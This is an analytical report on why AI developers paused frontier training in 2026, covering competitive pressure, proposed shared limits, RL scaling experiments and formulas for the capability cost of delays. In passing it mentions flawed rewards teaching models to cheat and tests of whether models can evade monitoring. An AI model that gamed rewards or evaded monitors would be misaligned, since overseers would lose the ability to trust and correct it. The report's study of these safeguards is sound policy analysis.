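In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches quotes another warning, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have legal reasons to list every plausible risk, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages, so the warnings don't show how much harm it expected. Existing products continue to earn money during a pause, so most of any loss would come later, if customers left for a better model.

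Developers' fear of rivals is harder to manage. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but gains by defecting whatever the other does. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion of the statement.

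The dilemma is worse the more ground a slower developer loses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely by learning from the outputs of American models, copying proven efficiency gains and buying similar RL environments. If all the American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer release holds would probably preserve it. This offers some reassurance to a government considering a rule for every American company, but not to OpenAI if it pauses while Anthropic carries on.

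Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026. A delay might worry investors, but so might a serious accident. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, which could suggest that investors did not mind the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Amodei's essay announcing the delay also contained good commercial news. It described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

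Staff pushed the companies towards caution. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause. If a company depends on a few specialists, losing them could delay a model longer than pausing a run would.

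The federal government seems to have put less direct pressure on developers. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release, and the federal review of new models was also voluntary. State politicians were more insistent. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing.

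### Anthropic's change of position

On 14 August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page risk report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, and Axios contrasted the two companies. They differed less than this suggested, because Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. That pause had probably begun, or was about to begin, when Anthropic published the report. Anthropic's statement and its pause are compatible if it regarded the pause as one of its safeguards, or as a precaution beyond them. But a reader of Anthropic's announcement could easily have concluded that its training was proceeding normally.

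In the autumn Anthropic went further and postponed the next model's pretraining, although no incident had prompted the delay. According to Rojas, it also restricted internal use of one model while it did more testing, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Amodei attributed the postponement to "a higher standard of safety", so the company had apparently raised its standard rather than only checking its safeguards against the existing one.

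### Proposals for shared limits

If fear of rivals discourages pauses, a shared rule could help. In a 28 July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several leading developers asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

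The letter calls for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, so a company can endorse it and continue training as before. The state lawmakers' demand that developers reach their own agreement immediately avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the federal government acting first.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They would not train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman supports common limits and suggested that discussing the measure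 could advance the safety standards that developers had agreed to establish under the White House Accords.

A model's loss on a text is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each correct next token. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, while a recent model that began to produce major mathematical results had about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

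The main objection is that loss does not take RL into account. Pachocki acknowledges this, as well as the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data, the lack of a direct link to useful tasks, and the unknown minimum that loss can reach. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the point about RL with data from both companies. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") gives these figures, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

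| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that limiting pretraining alone would push developers to rely more on RL, in which flawed rewards can teach models to cheat. He favours combining measures such as benchmarks run after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company.

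Larsen and two colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project raise two further problems. First, a company could manipulate the measure. In their deliberately crude example, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Second, researchers would continue to discover better training methods while the limit applied, and a company could use them all at once if it broke or left the agreement. They still support Pachocki's proposal, ideally with limits on those discoveries too. They argue that an incomplete standard can be improved, and that a delay is valuable even if faster progress follows. Their argument is persuasive for a first agreement, but a limit on loss alone would have permitted every large RL run that OpenAI paused in 2026, provided the base model was below the agreed capability level.

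Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses a different danger, that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can understand them. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

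Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that the essay does not provide for anyone to check the records. The wait may also delay Anthropic's research only slightly, because its researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, 14 days of work without it would have taken 12.7 days with it, so they lose about 1.3 days. If it would double their speed, they lose a week. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when its developers most need time to study it.

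Amodei wants a law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every company near the frontier, with an agency able to extend it. On the same assumptions, the wait would set research back five to eight days if the new model made research 10% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubled the speed. Because rivals would face the same delay, the law would reduce the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its pause commitment. Amodei also wants the authorities to be able to block training, including training of models for internal use, when safety measures do not match a model's capabilities. No such outside veto applied to the pauses of 2026.

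Tech Trenches argues that such requirements favour established companies. Anthropic could handle mandatory tests and a three-month wait more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier spares most small developers, but not a challenger that has just reached it. The blogger also points to a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress a few weeks earlier. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei's essay proposes much wider powers but does not name a bill or sponsor.

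### Are self-judged pauses publicity?

The blog Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's self-judged delay as marketing. The company released Opus 5.5 in September and new Fable and Mythos models in November. Its shares began trading ten days after the November release, and it announced the delay eleven days after that. According to the blog, Anthropic's warnings about danger repeatedly appear close to a product launch or fundraising event.

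The blogger admits there is no proof that anyone planned the timing. The timing is also weak evidence of a plan, because Anthropic released models in September, October and November, so almost any announcement that autumn would have fallen near a launch. The company also first disclosed the delay as a business risk, in a legal document that could have discouraged investors.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended voluntary pauses more generally after OpenAI's August announcement. She argued that pacing requires only that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and not that they delay for a fixed period. On this view, a short pause can be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a real problem, even if it also brings good publicity. OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring fit that description better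 than a delay with no visible result except a later start date.

Toner's defence still depends on who decides what is reasonable. In arguing for legislation, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Tech Trenches applies that sentence to Anthropic's 14-day rule.

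## What experiments show about the gain from more reinforcement learning

A training pause makes a released model weaker only if the missing RL would have improved it. Frontier developers publish little about how their models improve during RL, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on smaller models. In these experiments, performance usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. The capability lost by stopping early therefore depends mostly on how far along the run is.

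### The curve of performance against compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain from more reinforcement learning in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems that a program could mark. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of the training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. The pass rate is the share of these attempts that were correct.

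The pass rates fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R(C) is the model's pass rate after that much compute. R₀ is its pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

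The early part of a run predicted the rest well. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours followed it closely. Results for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, also followed its curve when extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The predictions depended heavily on the formula used. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, implied that the 8-billion-parameter model would eventually solve every problem, but it was levelling off at around 65%. Three repeats of one run gave slightly different ceilings, so the researchers adopted an error margin of two percentage points.

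Only stable training methods behave this predictably. The researchers' initial method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours because the model's answers grew so long that the software cut many of them off. Stopping such a run early would not make the final model less capable.

### What the last quarter of a run adds

Suppose a hypothetical model starts at a pass rate of 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.70 and a B of 1. It scores 0.60 after compute of three times C_mid and 0.62 after four times. If a pause removes the last quarter of a run planned for four times C_mid, the model's pass rate is two percentage points lower.

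The same cut lowers the score more if the run is still on the steep part of the curve. If the developer had planned to stop at C_mid, the finished model would score 0.50. With three quarters of that compute, it would score 0.47, almost three points lower.

Real runs differ more than this because their curves are steeper. The table shows the formula's results for the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted to three runs of ScaleRL, their recommended method. The losses for these runs are upper limits because they are calculated as if the model could solve nothing before RL.

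| Run | Planned compute | Share of total gain made by three quarters | Share made by the end | Loss from cutting the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, late on the curve | 4 × C_mid | 75% | 80% | 2.0 points |
| Invented example, early on the curve | 1 × C_mid | 43% | 50% | 2.9 points |
| ScaleRL, ordinary answer length | 16,000 GPU-hours | 95.2% | 97.2% | at most 1.2 points |
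| ScaleRL, long answers | 16,000 GPU-hours | 53.0% | 66.0% | at most 8.4 points |
| ScaleRL, longest run | 100,000 GPU-hours | 96.4% | 97.7% | at most 0.9 points |

After 16,000 GPU-hours, one of these runs had almost finished improving, while another still had a third of its gain to come, so stopping both at that point would lose much more of the second run's gain. The first model could write about 14,000 tokens per attempt and the second about 32,000. The longer limit slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645. Frontier agents work on far longer tasks than either model, so their runs may still be improving quickly after an amount of compute that would bring a simple maths run close to its ceiling.

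A developer may also recover the loss by improving its method during the pause. In one of the experiments, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the last quarter of the longest run added. The fix mattered much less alongside the researchers' other improvements, so a developer with a mature method will probably gain less, especially if it spends the pause mainly on security, as OpenAI did in the summer.

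### Whether frontier runs level off

The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training tasks. A frontier developer can add harder tasks as the old ones become easy, which might keep performance improving.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), one of the few disclosures from a large developer, is consistent with this. It reports "log-linear" growth in the model's success on its training tasks and smooth improvement on tasks it had not seen. Log-linear growth means that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. Such growth never reaches a plateau where a late pause would make little difference, so cutting the last quarter of a run loses about an eighth of what a tenfold increase would add, however long the run has lasted.

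Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted log-linear and S-shaped curves to the first 200 steps of two runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run trained on maths and code flattened in line with the S-shaped one. Both runs were fairly predictable on maths and on average scores, but less so on coding and planning. A developer that pauses partway through a run may therefore not know whether the rest of it would have improved the model much.

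Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the returns at the frontier from charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the online version of his analysis, reports that the models' scores on AIME, a competition maths exam, rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. That is 15 or 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the last quarter of a run would add about two points. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that such increases in compute were possible only because RL started from a very low base, and that they will soon be impractical.

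Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models provides a rough check using a broader index. On that index, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1, with almost the same pretraining loss. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1. If RL explains the whole difference in score, and the score rose linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, the last quarter of o3's RL compute added at most 0.8 points.

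These estimates may be out of date. Epoch AI's *How Persistent Is the Inference Cost Burden?* replies to Ord that data on RL scaling are limited and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. If a GPU-hour of RL now improves a model more than it did then, losing one to a pause may also reduce the model's capability more.

The amount of RL has also grown enormously. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A tenfold increase would raise RL to 37.5% of that pretraining compute, and a second tenfold increase would raise it to 375%. Growth at that pace cannot continue for many generations. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*.

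Industry analysts still credit RL with much of the recent progress. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that AI progress sped up on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have benefited equally. A long pause in RL should therefore first affect scores in coding and maths, where answers are easier to check.

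### Long agent tasks

Khatri and colleagues did not study agents like those in the runs OpenAI paused, and nobody has published a comparable curve for a frontier agent.

Smaller experiments show large gains from short runs. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that RL on coding tasks of up to 200 turns added 10 percentage points to the score of a 30-billion-parameter model. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), the average reward of an agent that answers science and maths questions rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 in 60 training steps. If the rise was roughly even, the last 15 steps added 0.11, a far larger share of the total gain than the last quarter of the longest maths run added. However, runs this short cover only the early part of the learning curve, and a higher reward on training tasks does not necessarily make a model more useful to customers.

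Longer tasks also need more compute. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier work by Hilton and colleagues, who found that lengthening a task changed the coefficient of the best scaling relationship but not its exponent. If this is also true of language-model agents, RL on longer tasks would need more compute, but the scaling exponent would stay the same.

Some tasks may have no such scaling law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games and used small runs to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. They could predict an agent's Elo rating, which depends on how often it outscores other agents on the same levels, but not its average score. In one of the games, Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. They attribute this to a known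 problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning the others, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. These were small agents trained from scratch, not language models. But if frontier agents also improve unevenly, two missing weeks of RL could have brought a sudden advance or almost no progress.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain what the extra training teaches. The researchers put a 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version in identical situations partway through a task. The trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of those in a grid game called FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before each choice, the trained model did better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. It then completed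 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

RL mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, and the benefit was clearest late in a task. If a pause cut a model's RL short, a customer who leaves it working as an agent for hours might therefore notice the difference much more than one who uses it to write short pieces of code.

### New abilities or greater reliability

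Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to do new things or makes it better at choosing among things it can already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures the model's reliability on a single attempt. With hundreds of attempts, pass@k gives an idea of the full range of problems it can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RL doesn't give models new abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. During one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while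 the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On one test, the original model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used valid reasoning. They concluded that RL made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach. They left open whether much longer training, or training on multi-turn tasks, would do more.

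The main reply on longer training is ProRL, by Liu and colleagues. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, with special measures to keep the training stable, and found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises the claim as follows: a model trained with prolonged RL can solve some problems that the original model cannot solve even with extensive sampling.

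At least one team has cancelled a planned run because of this debate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a test on 30 problems with 64 attempts at each. The original model solved 20 and the RL-trained model solved 19, and the trained model failed all ten problems that the original had failed. The team concluded that a longer run would produce nothing new. The report acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that the team never tried the ProRL method. The decision also makes sense only for a team that wants new abilities, since more RL could still have made the model more reliable.

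Later experiments suggest that each side is right about some tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that RL extends what a model can do only if pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the training problems are at the edge of the model's ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that a model may need other training before RL if it lacks the basic skills that a task combines. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can fail to learn some problems even when it sometimes earns a reward on them.

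Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model. After RL on maths, its pass@1 improved on one set of AIME problems, but its pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model can make gains like the second result just by using rare strategies more often, even though such gains look like a new ability. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the original model's attempts uses a strategy that solves a particular problem. The model then has about a 10% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the model use that strategy in one of every 100 attempts, it is almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, without having learned a new strategy.

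For this reason, the distinction matters less to users than to theorists, especially on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds complex abilities by improving the simpler ones they consist of. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in three. Zhu and colleagues' agents improved mostly by recovering from mistakes, which complicates this explanation, but the effect was similar, and the trained agents stayed ahead of the original ones however many attempts each had. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds that RL extends what agents can do on tasks that require combining several uses of a tool.

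*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. The evidence so far suggests that more RL on short, familiar problems mainly makes a model more reliable, while RL on long or unfamiliar tasks can give it abilities that are new for practical purposes. All these studies used models much smaller than those at the frontier, and they mostly used tasks that a program can grade.

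### Replacing missing training with compute at the time of use

If the missing RL would mostly have made a model more reliable, the developer can partly compensate by using more compute on each answer, letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best.

Ord estimates that OpenAI's models gained roughly as much from 100 times more compute at the time of use as from 10,000 times more RL compute. If the same relationship applies to small changes, a model that has missed the last quarter of its RL needs about 15% more compute per answer to catch up, and one that has missed half needs about 41% more. These increases are small, but the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for RL only once. It must then raise prices, accept lower profits or limit use.

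In the run by Yue and colleagues, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%. If every problem were equally hard, the original model would slightly exceed that with two attempts per problem, getting at least one correct answer on 45% of them. Real problems vary in difficulty, so it would need more attempts. Making several attempts works best when something can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run tests to find out which attempt succeeded, but someone asking for business advice has no such test, so extra attempts may only give them more answers to choose from.

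Developers already sell extra compute of this kind. Muse Spark's "Contemplating" mode runs several agents in parallel, which improves its answers without making users wait much longer. A company whose next model received less RL than planned could introduce or expand a similar mode to keep its best published scores rising.

On long tasks, extra compute helps less evenly. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten models on research and engineering tasks that take hours. As the models worked for longer, their average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. In simulations, a rule for stopping unpromising attempts saved about a third of the time and reduced scores by only 2% to 3%. Because the last hours of work added little for many models, a developer could not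 rely on longer running times to make up for missing training.

Giving agents more time can even widen the gap between models with more and less RL. When Zhu and colleagues allowed their agents only a few turns, the RL-trained version had little or no advantage over the original, and on some tasks it did worse. Its lead grew with more turns because it was better at using them to correct its mistakes. Their comparison was with a model that had no RL, whereas a model whose run is paused has had most of its RL and has probably already learned much of this skill. But if the missing weeks would have made the model better at recovering from errors, customers running long tasks could not fully make up for the lost training by letting the agent work for longer.

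## Calculating how far a pause delays available capability

Running a model with more compute only partly makes up for missing training, so a developer may prefer to finish a paused run and release the model later. The length of the delay depends on the rest of the schedule.

### The delay formula

A simple model of that schedule needs three assumptions. The developer completes all the planned training before release. Tests on the finished model take equally long whenever they start. Other preparations, such as building safeguards and setting aside chips to serve customers, continue during the pause. The developer releases the model once the tests and the preparations are both complete. Then:

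release delay = max(0, D − F − r)

D is the length of the pause in days. F is the slack, or how long training can slip without moving the release date, and r is the time the developer later recovers. If F + r exceeds D, the release is on time.

A hypothetical run is due to finish on 1 August, followed by two weeks of tests. The tests would end on 15 August, but the safeguards won't be ready until 20 August, which leaves five days of slack. The developer pauses the run for 14 days and later makes up three of them. Training ends on 12 August and testing on 26 August, so the release is six days late.

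A second pause in the same run adds more delay than it would on its own, because the first has used up the slack in the schedule. If this developer had to stop for another six days and recovered none of them, the release would be 12 days late. A six-day pause alone, also with no recovery, would have delayed the release by one day.

Slack also differs between releases. The first version of Astra did not depend on the large RL run that OpenAI had paused, but a later version that did could have been delayed by weeks.

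Work done during a pause can raise r. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations. If such experiments expose a faulty reward before the large run starts, they can prevent a rollback like the one in February, when Anthropic lost three days of training. Staff can also test a saved checkpoint during the pause, leaving less to test at the end. After the restart, the developer can add chips. If a run with 30 days left goes 25% faster, it finishes in 24 days, so r is six days. Extra chips help less when single rollouts take many hours, because they do not shorten each rollout much.

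New safety rules can also make r negative. If they make the last 30 days of training take 10% longer, the developer loses three more days. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

An abandoned run needs a separate calculation because the developer has to repeat work as well as wait. The time lost is the pause plus the training done since the last usable checkpoint, and this total replaces D in the formula. Suppose a developer abandons a run on day 40 and waits six days before starting again. It loses nine days if it can use the checkpoint from day 37, but 46 if it has to return to the pretrained base. Which checkpoint is usable depends on when the model learned the behaviour that ended the run. The six-day pause may have been the smaller part of the time lost on the research model that OpenAI abandoned in September.

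### How long models wait after training

Developers rarely publish the day on which training ends, but a few intervals are known at least roughly.

| Model | End of training | Public release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About seven months |
| First Mythos generation (Claude Fable 5) | By 26 March 2026 | 9 June 2026 | At least 75 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026 or later | From 3 September 2026 | About four weeks or less |
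| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 97 days |

OpenAI itself gave the date for GPT-4, and it spent the following months testing and adjusting the model. Anthropic had a similar wait before releasing its first Claude. Amodei said in a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe.

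The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the date for Model 2 and reports that Anthropic finished Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 was exploratory, so its delay is a poor guide to the delay for products. Anthropic released new Fable and Mythos models in November. If one of them came from Model 4, Anthropic released it about one to ten weeks after finishing Model 4.

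The wait between training and release has slack to absorb a training pause only if it is spent on work that can go ahead without the finished model, such as writing misuse classifiers or negotiating with a government. Tests that need the finished model start later if training ends later. A six-month hold of the kind Anthropic chose for the first Claude could absorb a two-week pause if the company was waiting for better safety methods, but not if it needed six months with the final model. Astra's short interval left little room for either kind of work.

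### From days to capability

The average loss of capability is the rate of progress multiplied by the delay. There are two widely used measures of that rate.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, the scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best public score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year, so a pause of a given length now delays more than twice as many points of improvement.

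The other measure is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the time the model takes, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

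Time horizons grow exponentially. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. With the larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days.

A third rate comes from work inside an AI developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October, an average gain of 3.3 percentage points a month. The table applies each rate to three delays.

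| Release delay | ECI | Time horizon, doubling every 131 days | Time horizon, doubling every seven months | OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 points lower | 7% shorter | 4% shorter | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Six weeks | 1.6 points lower | 20% shorter | 13% shorter | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Three months | 3.5 points lower | 38% shorter | 26% shorter | 10 percentage points lower |

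At the faster doubling rate, a six-week delay would give users a model with an eight-hour horizon on a date when they would otherwise have had one with a ten-hour horizon.

These results are more precise than the measurements behind them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on the ECI, with a 90% confidence interval from 158.7 to 164.4, so a six-week delay is well within the error for one model. Time horizons are even less precise, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

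The horizon figures may also exaggerate the loss. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Models therefore moved from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in horizons since 2023 came from models passing through the easier range. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google is far below what the horizon charts imply, and that at OpenAI it grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on those charts predicted. The ECI is the safer of the two public measures for estimating the loss from a short delay.

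### Temporary and persistent shortfalls

Available capability rises in steps, so users do not experience the average loss directly. A developer that improves by 14 ECI points a year and releases a model every 60 days adds 2.3 points with each release. If one release is two weeks late, users wait an extra 14 days for all 2.3 points. If every release is two weeks late, users are 2.3 points behind for 14 days out of every 60, which averages to the 0.5 points shown in the table.

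The shortfall disappears if the next run still starts on its original date, for instance because it could not have begun before new chips arrived. It lasts if each run needs the staff and computers used by the one before it, because every later model is then two weeks late too. Even then, the delay stays at two weeks, and the shortfall in points grows only if progress speeds up.

A change in how the developer trains can also make a shortfall last. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more compute, so the overhead varies a good deal between jobs. In an RL run, the monitoring applies to the rollouts and not to the weight updates. If, for illustration, rollouts take 80% of the compute in a 60-day run, the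 run needs 0.8 × 20% = 16% more compute, which adds 9.6 days on the same hardware. If rollouts take only half the compute, monitoring adds six days.

The ten days that monitoring adds are shorter than a two-week pause, but they recur with every run. The total delay exceeds that pause after two runs and exceeds a six-week delay after five. If a developer's 60-day runs are part of a 120-day cycle, and each cycle starts when the last one ends, monitoring stretches the cycle to almost 130 days and slows progress from 14 ECI points a year to 13. The developer falls about four weeks further behind its old schedule every year.

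This is close to a worst case, since OpenAI already monitored its frontier RL runs to some extent. A developer could also avoid the delay by buying 16% more computing. And if monitoring catches a problem on the third day of a run, the developer may avoid having to abandon the run on the fortieth. A pause provides this protection only if staff use the time to build something they can keep using afterward.

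### When other developers keep releasing

The capability available on the market is that of the best released model, whichever developer made it. If one developer is late, the market loses only the difference between the delayed model and the best rival model, and only until a rival closes that difference.

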